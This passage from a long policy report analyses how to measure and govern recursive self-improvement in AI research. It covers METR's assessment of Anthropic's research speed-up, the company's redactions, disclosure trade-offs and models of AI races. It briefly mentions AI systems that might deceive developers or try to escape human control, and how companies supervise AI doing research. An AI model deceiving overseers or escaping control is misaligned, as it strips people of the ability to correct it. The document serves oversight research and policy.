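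Their proposed reports would help governments judge how likely an intelligence explosion is by showing how far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes such as training runs hold back progress, and how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. To detect that an explosion has begun, governments would track the share of research contributions that AI makes and the pace of algorithmic improvement. To judge whether people are still in control, governments would find out how companies supervise AI systems that do research, when companies let AI take part in important research decisions, and what has gone wrong.

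Only the reports about likelihood resemble a detailed model, and a government could do much of its preparation without them. Chan and colleagues argue that preparations have to come before an explosion because progress during one would outpace normal policymaking. A government that already considers an explosion plausible can write emergency plans and improve its defences against AI-assisted attacks before it knows which bottleneck matters most. It would need the details later if it wanted to restrict particular parts of the research.

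CSET wants better information because its workshop participants thought that automated AI research could cause "major strategic surprise", with progress accelerating in secret until its effects suddenly became very large. They disagreed about what happens as AI takes over more tasks. Progress might accelerate, fade as improvements get harder to find, or stall on tasks that AI can't do. It might also keep creating new kinds of work for people.

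CSET suggests evidence that could help tell these apart. A company that laid off junior engineers while hiring research scientists would probably expect to automate engineering soon. If researchers kept having to take on new kinds of tasks as AI learned the old ones, people would be more likely to stay central to the work. A growing gap between a company's internal and public models would suggest that it considered its best AI too valuable to share. This evidence is more specific than an overall rate, but a government could collect it without recording where each experiment is delayed.

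Even a perfect model of one company's research loop would leave out some of what governments need to know. CSET's participants disagreed about whether AI that excels at AI research would quickly become good at other things, such as biology or manufacturing. If it needed a lot of new data or slow real-world trials in each field, governments would have more time to respond, but they couldn't work out how much from the model.

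Jackson, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true RSI, and which of the ways companies arrange the loop need stronger safeguards. Answering requires knowing, for example, whether an AI system can change its successor's training without a person's approval. Two companies with the same pace of progress could need very different rules because they arrange the loop differently, which an elasticity would not show.

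The UK's AISI is looking for evidence that would help governments and the public keep track of automation. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) says that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. AISI plans to work out better practices with the companies, which could later inform technical standards. It does not seek to impose requirements, so decisions based on this evidence would for now remain largely with the companies.

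### Sharing effort between safety and capabilities

A company also has to decide how much of its AI workforce should work on safety. Forethought suggests, as a rough example, that once AI greatly accelerates research, a company should use at least twice as much compute to run AI on solving alignment as to run it on improving capabilities. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) Checking whether a company does this takes little more than accounting, but the two kinds of work are hard to separate, which is partly why Forethought is less sure of this proposal than of its others.

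The ratio doesn't show whether safety research is keeping up. Suppose AI doubles the pace of capability research but speeds up safety research by only 20%. In six months, the company would make as much capability progress as it used to make in a year, but only 0.6 of the safety progress it used to make in a year. To see this gap, the company needs to know the overall rates of both capability and safety progress. The safety rate is much harder to measure because safety research has no agreed equivalent of a capability index.

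To close the gap, a company would need to know what slows safety research down. It could find out with a detailed model of safety research, just as it could use a model of capability research to find the delays there. If a manager then used the model to speed up safety research, the safety team would welcome it. Some improvements, such as better coding agents, would help both kinds of research. Others, such as a faster way to check whether an AI is deceiving its developers, might help mostly with safety. A team worried about accelerating capabilities could start by modelling safety research.

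However, protection takes more than research. Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. In cybersecurity, AI could speed up both attack and defence. The extra effort safety needs therefore depends on the danger, and a single ratio would be too high for some risks and too low for others.

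### Would anyone act on it?

Accurate information is useless if the people who receive it can't or won't use it. Forecasts of RSI may be hard to use because they can change very quickly. Before METR published its October estimate, the member of Lifland and colleagues' group who expected the fastest progress gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. After the estimate, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also warned that they had written their update quickly and that it might contain errors.

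A company that had scheduled its protections for 2029 would now be late, which is mainly a reason not to tie safety measures to a predicted date. A company can prepare them now and apply them when a measurement reaches an agreed level, without forecasting when that will happen. It can also act on a range. If the estimated pace is between 1.3 and 3, and a pace of 3 would be dangerous, the company can require strong evidence that the true pace is low before it continues.

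Disagreement about the evidence is harder to deal with. CSET found that people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can both explain away results that seem to contradict their views. If AI has difficulty with some task, one side may see a fundamental limit and the other a problem with its software tools. The two sides could still agree beforehand that a particular result would trigger a pause, even if they disagree about how likely that result is.

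Developers might also ignore an inconvenient finding or rewrite the threshold. Anthropic's case will test this. In November the company said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. If Anthropic met the threshold and changed nothing, the measurements would have had little value for that decision, even if they were accurate.

Some evidence suggests that scrutiny can change what a company discloses. METR asked for earlier indicators after the February report, and by August Anthropic's private report included a leading indicator that let METR calculate its own figure, though METR's criticism may not have been the reason. Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he thinks they reveal a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose. Disclosure can't force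 a company to keep its commitments, but it makes broken ones easier to notice.

This objection is more serious for a detailed model than for an overall rate. Research managers decide where to put people and chips every week, whereas a company may face a decision about pausing only once or twice a year. If the managers use the model but the executives ignore its warnings, it speeds up research without improving safety. A team could reduce this risk by getting the executives to commit to specific responses before collecting the data.

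A credible forecast that AI progress is about to accelerate could start a race. Chan and colleagues warn that a country could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might threaten or take pre-emptive action. Forethought points out that when progress depends mostly on chips, a company can rule out a sudden leap by a rival by estimating how many chips the rival has. That estimate can't rule out a leap that comes from better software.

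The overall rate is the alarming part of such a forecast, and many safety thresholds also depend on it, so keeping the detailed model private would do little to prevent a race. Keeping the rate secret is also risky, because a rival may assume that progress is faster than it is. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about incidents and agree on norms for reporting early-warning indicators. If a government could verify that foreign companies were not accelerating, it would have less reason to rush its own.

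## Who sees the detail: redaction, outside evaluators and disclosure

A detailed model of a company's research can speed up AI only if it reaches people who do AI research, and it can improve safety only if it reaches people who can slow that research, check it or prepare for its results. Some people can do both, so it matters who gets the details.

### Four audiences

| Audience | What the details could speed up | What they could make safer |
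|---|---|---|
| The developer whose research the model describes | Its own research, by showing what to fix | Its decisions about when to pause and which protections to prepare |
| Rival developers | Their research, where they have the same bottlenecks | Their own preparations, if the same warning signs apply to them |
| Outside evaluators and governments | Little directly, though a government could pass details to its own country's companies | Checks on the developer's claims, and limits on the right inputs |
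| The public, including independent researchers | Whatever rivals gain, because rivals read public documents | Correction of mistakes, and pressure on companies and governments |

A developer can't hide a model of recursive self-improvement from its rivals without also hiding it from the public. Even then, the developer still has the model, along with the data, staff and chips to act on it.

Suppose, with invented dates, that the leading developer will reach a dangerous capability in two years and its closest rival three months later. A detailed model of the leader's research would save 24 days for any company that used it. If the leader uses the model and keeps it secret, only the leader arrives 24 days early. If the leader publishes it, both do. The first dangerous system appears on the same day either way, and secrecy only widens the gap between the companies from about 91 days to about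 115. A wider gap could give the leader time to be careful, or push the rival to take more risks to catch up.

Secrecy is more useful if the model describes the rival's research, because publishing it could help the leader and so make the first dangerous system arrive sooner. Secrecy is also more useful if companies learn a lot from one another, as in Burtsev's scenarios with heavy sharing, because a faster rival would then make discoveries that the leader could use.

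### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public example of outsiders using internal data to study a developer's feedback loop. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

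METR interviewed about fifteen employees. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists the internal data it saw, which covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area of training, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

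The public part of the assessment centres on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how quickly they rose afterwards. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's models are also running out of room to improve on the benchmarks, and progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work.

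METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

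Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. He also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The evaluators therefore seem to have learned something from inside access that they could not have learned from public data, which is the main argument for giving them that access.

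### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It could publish the speed-up in benchmark scores, the rough share due to AI, and its general conclusions about compute and bottlenecks.

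The material Anthropic redacted closely matches what a detailed model would contain. The remaining text is enough to judge whether progress has doubled, which is the criterion in Anthropic's own safety threshold, but the public has to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

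Anthropic had to read the full draft to decide what to remove. Under this arrangement, the company that can use the details to speed up its own research sees the fullest version, while everyone else gets a version without them. This may not have helped Anthropic much, because it had supplied the data, but if METR's analysis contained anything new about Anthropic's bottlenecks, Anthropic could have learned it.

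Anthropic told METR that it was holding back details that could help its rivals go faster. Members of the UK Parliament then asked for more detail, and on 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December.

In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) tells the committee that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. White says the information was redacted because it is highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the full assessment or the missing information. White accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and calls it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

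### Why the redactions are weak evidence

Anthropic's explanation does not confirm that detailed knowledge of AI research speeds it up, because companies with different motives would make the same redaction. A company that cared only about profit would hide anything that could help a rival, and so would a company that cared only about slowing AI down. If each would have redacted the bottleneck analysis with a probability of 95%, learning that Anthropic redacted it should leave the odds between the two motives unchanged.

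Both motives suggest that Anthropic thinks rivals could use the details, which is some evidence that they could. But information can be commercially sensitive without speeding anyone up. METR published its assessment in the same month that Anthropic planned to go public, when a forecast for an unreleased model could have affected what investors were willing to pay.

The objection in the opening example is about the developer speeding itself up, and the redactions are even weaker evidence for that. Anthropic was worried about what other companies would learn, and nothing in its explanation suggests that METR's analysis taught Anthropic's own managers anything.

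To tell the motives apart, someone would have to look at cases where they would lead to different redactions. A large customer's negotiated price is commercially sensitive but would not help anyone train a better model. A training method that all the leading companies already use gives none of them much advantage over the others, but publishing it could still speed up smaller developers. METR has seen the redacted passages and could sort them by how much publishing them would help a rival's research and how much it would hurt Anthropic's business. It could then publish the totals without revealing the contents.

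As part of the assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A rival would learn very little about how to do research from the ratio, so a wish to avoid accelerating others does not explain the decision well. A lack of time or a wish to avoid embarrassment might explain it.

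Whether a company shares such findings with its own staff would be better evidence of its motives. A company that thinks a detailed account of its bottlenecks is dangerous because it speeds up AI should hesitate to give it to its own research managers, while a company worried only about competition would share it with them immediately. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic keeps such findings from its managers.

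Some evidence also favours Anthropic. White notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that AI safety legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would slow Anthropic as well as its rivals. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would have less reason to ask for such a law, although supporting a law is easy before it passes.

### The limits on Claude Fable 5

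In June 2026, Anthropic restricted outsiders' use of its new model, Claude Fable 5, for developing frontier AI, but remained free to use its best model for its own research. The restrictions raise the same problem as the redactions, except that they withhold a research tool instead of information.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected to Anthropic's policy in a thread that Willison (2026) quotes. He argues that if a company wants to slow recursive self-improvement and has the top-ranked model, it should agree not to use that model for frontier research and should give everyone else access to it. He thinks Anthropic's policy does the opposite, which lets the frontier advance and concentrates power in the company that is already ahead. Howard himself does not want to slow self-improvement and would rather make it as widely available as possible, but he thinks companies calling for a slowdown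 should restrain themselves first.

The frontier could still advance under this rule, although Howard says that "by definition" it would not. A company in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one. It would then have to stop using its new model for research, while the former leader could use that model to retake the lead. Progress might still be slower than if the leader could use its best model continuously, especially if the leader has the most compute and the best researchers.

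The objection to Anthropic is stronger than the proposed rule. Restricting only outsiders delays followers, and in the earlier example delaying a follower did not postpone the first dangerous system. There can be good reasons to delay followers, for instance if they are more reckless, but these depend on a comparison between companies that the restricted ones are unlikely to accept on trust.

### Which data would help whom

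Some information that outsiders need may be of little use to a rival. Cunningham and colleagues list data that they think AI companies could measure and share with the public. They consider three unknowns the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes directly to research, for example as a share of technical advances.

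The paper does not rank its requests by risk, so the ratings below are this report's analysis, not findings. They run roughly from safest to riskiest.

| Data | Use to outsiders | Use to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, as one figure a year | High, because the estimated loop gain depends heavily on it | Low: a rival learns that gains are possible but not how to get them |
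| Total research spending, adjusted for prices | Medium: it shows how fast research effort is growing | Low |
| Share of technical advances made by AI | High, if companies agree on how to count | Low |
| Randomised trial of a new model against the previous one | High: it measures the least certain link in the loop | Low to medium: a rival learns how much the extra capability is worth |
| Shares of spending on people, data, experiments and running AI | High: there is no public data on the last of these | Medium: a rival could copy the split |
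| Staff interviews about what AI does badly | Medium | Medium to high: they suggest what to train next |
| Trial giving teams random amounts of labour and compute | High | High: a rival gets the answer without paying for the trial |
| Compute for experiments, by research area | Medium | High: it shows where the developer expects progress |
| Results of AI agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | High | High: they show which work to give to agents |

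A figure for the whole company generally helps outsiders more than rivals, while a breakdown by area or task helps rivals more. The trial with random budgets is an exception, because the single number it could produce would help any similar company divide its budget.

Companies would have to agree on how to count AI's share of advances before the figure meant much. If a person chooses the question and AI designs, runs and analyses the experiment, either could get the credit. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, so counting only the advances AI makes by itself might give a share near zero, even at a company where AI takes part in almost every advance.

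According to these ratings, growth in algorithmic efficiency is one of the best things to publish, but METR lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the things it could not describe. If Anthropic removed a single annual growth rate, fear of speeding up rivals is a poor explanation, although a surprisingly high rate might encourage them to search harder. That fear is a much better explanation if Anthropic removed a breakdown by training technique, because the breakdown would show rivals where to search.

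Outsiders usually estimate this growth from how much compute companies use to train their models, and Cunningham and colleagues ask for those figures from 2024 onwards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive, so Anthropic is unlikely to share the figures. It could instead calculate the growth rate itself and let an evaluator check the calculation.

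Outsiders can learn a lot from a rough figure. Anthropic published an eightfold rise in merged code, which taught rivals nothing about how to achieve the same result. Thomas Kwa of METR used the figure and standard economic assumptions to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed with the assumptions, but they could debate them because Anthropic had published the figure.

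Companies could also explain the figures they already publish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses how far the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff is the company's official view. It offers the precise interpretation that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if its technical employees did four hours' work in every hour. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. Anthropic could settle much of the confusion by saying whether it meant this, without giving its rivals anything to use.

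### Ranges and delays

A company that won't publish an exact figure could publish a range, which for some figures would be enough for outsiders. Suppose a company revealed that its algorithmic efficiency grows between threefold and fourfold a year. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, research effort triples every year, so the return to research would be between ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1 and ln 4 ÷ ln 3 = 1.26. With their other values unchanged, the loop gain would be between 0.59 and 0.74. The published estimates of threefold and tenfold growth give a wider range, from 0.59 to 1.2, so the company's range would be enough to show that the loop gain is below one, provided the other values hold.

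A range gives much less protection to spending shares. In the earlier illustrative formula, the best budget puts 20% into running AI. Suppose a company publishes that it spends "between 15% and 25%", and a rival with the same best budget copies one end of the range and divides the rest of its money sensibly. The rival would get about 0.9% less research effort at 15%, and about 0.7% less at 25%, than if it knew the exact figure, because small mistakes in a budget have little effect.

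Delay works better for spending shares, at least while they are changing quickly. In the earlier example, the best share for running AI rose from 5% to 20% in a year. A rival that copied the year-old figure would miss out on about 15% more research effort. Researchers studying how the loop works could still use the old figure, because they need to know how spending and progress moved together in the past.

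For early warning, however, a delay can be disastrous. If the pace of progress doubles every six months, a figure published six months late shows half the current pace. A company could reasonably delay its spending breakdown by a year but publish its overall rate of progress immediately.

### Confidential access

Evaluators can see details that a company won't publish. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about risk. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

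Outside evaluators are suited to seeing the details because they can check a safety claim but don't train models of their own. METR was able to tell the public that Anthropic had probably doubled its pace, and to say in its review of the August risk report that Anthropic might already have crossed its warning threshold. Rivals learned little about Anthropic's methods from either statement.

The evaluators' independence is harder to secure. Anthropic can decide whom to invite, what to redact and, as with the compute check, what to leave out. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. An evaluator who takes such a job brings what they know about other developers. An organisation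 that studies several companies could learn more than any of them about how their bottlenecks compare, and that comparison would be valuable to all of them.

Confidential evidence also makes it harder for a field to learn. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgments others can't examine. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. If only a few people can see the evidence, others can't find those people's mistakes or improve their methods.

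Anthropic could give the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment to a second evaluator, such as SecureBio or Accenture, which it is also working with. If both teams independently estimated a speed-up of about two, the public would have more reason to believe it, and rivals would be no better informed. It would also be useful to know if the estimates differed widely, for example 1.3 and 3.

Governments could compel Anthropic to disclose information that outside evaluators have to negotiate for. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants Congress to see the full assessment. But legislatures do much of their work in public, which makes it risky to give them secrets. A technical agency with secure facilities and staff who understand AI research would be safer, and could give legislators its conclusions. Refusing to show the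 assessment to a parliamentary committee is therefore consistent with either of Anthropic's stated motives. If Anthropic also refused an agency that could keep the information secure, fear of accelerating rivals would be a less convincing explanation.

### A model that the developer does not hold

None of these arrangements keeps the details from the developer. To do that, a body that does not build AI would have to hold the model. It would collect data from the company, fit the model in private, and report only the answers to questions agreed in advance, such as whether the pace of progress is likely to double within six months. The company would get the warning but not the model's ranking of bottlenecks.

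METR does not build AI, and it already analyses a developer's private data. To turn METR's assessments into this kind of arrangement, Anthropic would have to give up reading the full draft, or show it only to a few people who do not direct research. The second option is awkward because a reader has to understand the research very well to judge whether a passage would help a rival, and the people who do are mostly those who run it.

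The outside body's questions could also reveal what it has found. If it suddenly asked for six months of code-review records, the company's managers would guess that it had found a delay there. The body could hide its interest by collecting the same broad set of records every month, but this would mean more work for everyone. It would also depend on the company for experiments, since only the company can randomly assign budgets to its teams, and the company would see the results.

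Sometimes the developer has to know the reason for a warning. If progress is about to jump because AI will soon be able to take over the last task people still do, the safest response may be to keep people in charge of that task. The outside body could not recommend this without telling the developer which task is the bottleneck.

Above all, the developer still has its own data. If an outside body withholds its analysis, the company can hire an economist to do the same analysis. The arrangement is therefore most useful where the company lacks the skill to build the model or the comparison with other developers that makes the results informative.

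## Weighing the acceleration against the understanding

A team that builds a detailed model of RSI trades some preparation time for a chance of a better decision. Counting only risk, the trade is worth making if

(chance that the model changes a decision) × (risk which that change removes) > (days of acceleration) × (risk added per day of lost preparation)

Both sides are amounts of risk, such as percentage points on the chance of a global catastrophe, so the team can compare them directly.

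### The terms and who could estimate them

| Term | Meaning | Who could estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model changes a decision | How likely somebody is to take a safer course that a simpler measurement would not have prompted | The executives or officials who would make the decision |
| Risk which that change removes | How much the safer course lowers the chance of a catastrophe | Safety staff and outside risk assessors |
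| Days of acceleration | How much sooner dangerous AI arrives because the company used the model | Research managers, and economists with access to the company's records |
| Risk added per day of lost preparation | How much the chance of a catastrophe rises if the same AI arrives one day sooner | Forecasters, though only very roughly |

Somebody with no stake in the answer should collect the estimates, because the people who know most about a term may want a particular answer. A safety team that has spent months planning a model will tend to overrate the model's influence, and a research manager who wants the results will tend to underrate the acceleration.

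Risk per day is the hardest term to estimate. Chan and colleagues explain why it should be above zero. If dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, people have less time to adapt, or to agree to slow down or forgo them. We can't tell the size of the risk from this, and it depends partly on which capabilities speed up. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy, and show that narrow capabilities can accelerate alone. If that happened, a day of acceleration might take away a lot of preparation against hacking but very little against engineered viruses.

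The rule also leaves out the benefits of getting AI sooner. Someone who expects it to produce medical cures, for example, could reasonably accept more days of acceleration than the rule allows.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and that the model has a 5% chance of prompting a decision that lowers it by 3 points. On average, the model then lowers the risk by 0.15 points, about as much as 55 days of preparation would (0.15 × 365).

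In the earlier budgeting example, correcting the smaller error eventually brings AI progress forward by about 42 days. That is under this limit, so the company that made it should build the model. Correcting the larger error brings progress forward by about 248 days, which is over the limit, so the other company shouldn't.

The smaller case passes by only 0.035 points, and a mistaken model could easily reverse that result. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the executives take false reassurance from the model and drop a precaution, adding 3 points of risk. The average benefit then falls to 0.09 points, or 33 days, and the company should no longer build the model. A team that counts only the good decisions its work might prompt will overestimate the work's value.

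### Which inputs decide the answer

The next table starts from the 42-day case and makes one change at a time, except where a row states two.

| Change | Days the model is worth | Days it costs | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 42 | Yes |
| Larger budgeting error | 55 | 248 | No |
| Larger error, which the company would have corrected within six months anyway | 55 | At most 24 | Yes |
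| Loop gain of 0.9 instead of 0.585 | 55 | 174 | No |
| Loop gain of 0.9, and dangerous AI is a year away | 55 | 19 | Yes |
| Only research managers see the results | 0 | 42 | No |
| Executives commit in advance, which raises the chance of a changed decision to 20% | 219 | 42 | Yes |
| A year of preparation is worth 3 points instead of 1 | 18 | 42 | No |

How much a detailed model speeds up self-improvement depends mostly on how far the company is from its best allocation and how long it would have stayed away from it without the model. The loop gain has a large effect only if the company has many years to build up its lead.

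On the benefit side, the chance that the model changes a decision is the product of three other chances. It would be 5%, for example, if the results had a 50% chance of reaching somebody able to act, a 20% chance of calling for a different decision, and a 50% chance of persuading that person. If any of these is zero, the model has no safety benefit, however accurate it is. A team can probably do more to raise the chances of reaching and persuading that person, for instance by agreeing with the board that it will see the results, than to reduce the uncertainty in the loop gain.

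The team also doesn't know in advance which row describes its case. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the model would speed things up by 4 days and a 10% chance that it would do so by 248, the average is about 28 days, and the model passes. But nearly all of that average comes from the unlikely case, so the team should first check for it by asking the managers. The managers would correct a severe budgeting error whether or not anyone built the model. A model built after that correction would have much less left to speed up, so a safety team does the least harm by modelling a company that has just corrected its budget.

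### Building the model early or late

As the loop gain approaches one, the same correction to a budget eventually produces a bigger lead. But a warning may also be worth more, because the company is closer to an acceleration that could get out of control. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how far away the danger is.

This table shows how likely the model would have to be to change a decision, keeping the smaller budgeting error and the other numbers from the worked example.

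| Loop gain | Chance needed if dangerous AI is many years away | Chance needed if it is one year away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.585 | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 15.9% | 1.7% |

If the danger is distant, a rise in the loop gain from 0.585 to 0.9 roughly quadruples how likely the warning must be to change a decision for the model to be worth building. The model is then worth building only if that chance rises to at least 15%, three times the 5% in the example. If the danger is a year away, the chance needed hardly changes, and even a small improvement in the value of the warning is enough to justify the model. At a loop gain of exactly one, the company pulls ahead by about 20 days every year, so a model worth 55 days is worth building only if the danger is less than about three years away.

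If each day were worth twice as much in the final year, in line with Christiano's guess about safety research, the right-hand figures would double to between 3% and 3.5%, still below 5%.

A detailed model probably has its greatest advantage over simpler measurements just after the loop becomes self-amplifying, when overall progress can still look ordinary in Burtsev's model. Suppose that each cycle takes six months and that, without feedback, a small lead would shrink by almost two-thirds in a year. With a reproduction number of 1.05, the lead takes about 21 years to double, and with 1.5 it takes a little over two years. A company that noticed the feedback at 1.05 would have time to prepare, as long as the number wasn't climbing quickly. Once the acceleration is obvious in the overall rate of progress, a detailed model provides little extra warning.

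Burtsev also shows that self-amplification can end on its own as the remaining improvements get harder to find. The large figures in the middle column depend on the loop gain staying the same for many years, so they are probably too high.

### What rivals do with information about each other

The break-even rule doesn't account for the company's rivals. In a race, information can add risk without speeding up anyone's research, by changing how many precautions the competitors take.

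*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) gives the best-known version of this argument. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

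If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that is greater than one. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to worry about the runner-up, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e and takes few precautions when that lead is narrow. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners on safety, which strong teams don't need to do.

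The table gives the chance of a disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, it is safest for teams to know nothing, because they can't tell a close race from an easy one and so never gamble because the race is close. Otherwise, it is safer for teams to know only about themselves when skill matters a lot (the middle row), but safer for them to know about each other as well when enmity is low and skill matters less (the bottom row).

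A detailed model of a company's own research gives it better knowledge of its own capability, and publishing the model gives its rivals that knowledge too. But AI companies are already far from complete ignorance, because they release AI systems and publish benchmark scores. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns.

Later work qualifies that comparison. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* varies how decisive a small lead is. It finds that competitors relax when they discover that they are far apart and cut corners when they discover that they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, and in other races it makes everyone safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*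 describes the same two effects between states competing over a dangerous military technology.

A loop gain above one would make the AI race more decisive, because a small head start would keep growing. Information about who is ahead could therefore become more dangerous as self-sustaining acceleration gets closer. The danger also depends on whether the information helps anyone catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately adversarial competitor that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A published list of the leader's bottlenecks could help it catch up.

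Information is more helpful when companies want to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each raise the risk of a shared disaster by advancing their technology. If each can immediately see that the other has stopped, both stop by a predictable point. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until the disaster happens, because neither expects that stopping would lead the other to stop in time. But when firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster news can backfire by tempting each to wait for the other to stop first, and it takes much faster news to make stopping attractive again.

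In a related model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both race when the risk is low, both hold back when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities until release, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

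For both kinds of restraint, a company needs to know how capable its rival is and whether that rival has slowed down, but not where a shortage of chips delays the rival's experiments. Publishing that detail would speed up recursive self-improvement without making restraint easier.

### Warnings that rivals can hear

Even a warning with no technical detail can speed up a rival. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof of a dangerous capability. Defenders use the warning to protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most when rivals speed up, so they stay silent more often.

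Ding finds that voluntary warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory's only benefit from giving them is the lower risk. A laboratory that would itself suffer in the accident wouldn't accept the competitive disadvantage unless the protection was worth more. The reduction is no longer guaranteed if the laboratory also gains something else, such as a subsidy or publicity. In a numerical example with a moderate reward, a rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, and warnings lower the chance of an accident by 0.024 percentage points. With a larger reward, the rival always speeds up, and warnings raise the chance by 0.077 percentage points.

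Adding a confidential channel to the moderate-reward case lets laboratories with a lead tell defenders privately, so a public warning provokes less pursuit. The share of public warnings that the rival responds to falls to 8%, and the reduction in risk increases to 0.159 points.

These results probably understate the risk of public warnings about RSI. In Ding's model, a warning proves only that a hazard exists, and the rival has to guess how advanced the laboratory is. A company that announces a loop gain close to one tells its rivals directly how advanced it is. If the company is selling shares, it also has a reason besides safety to make the announcement.

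### Starting RSI when a rival might

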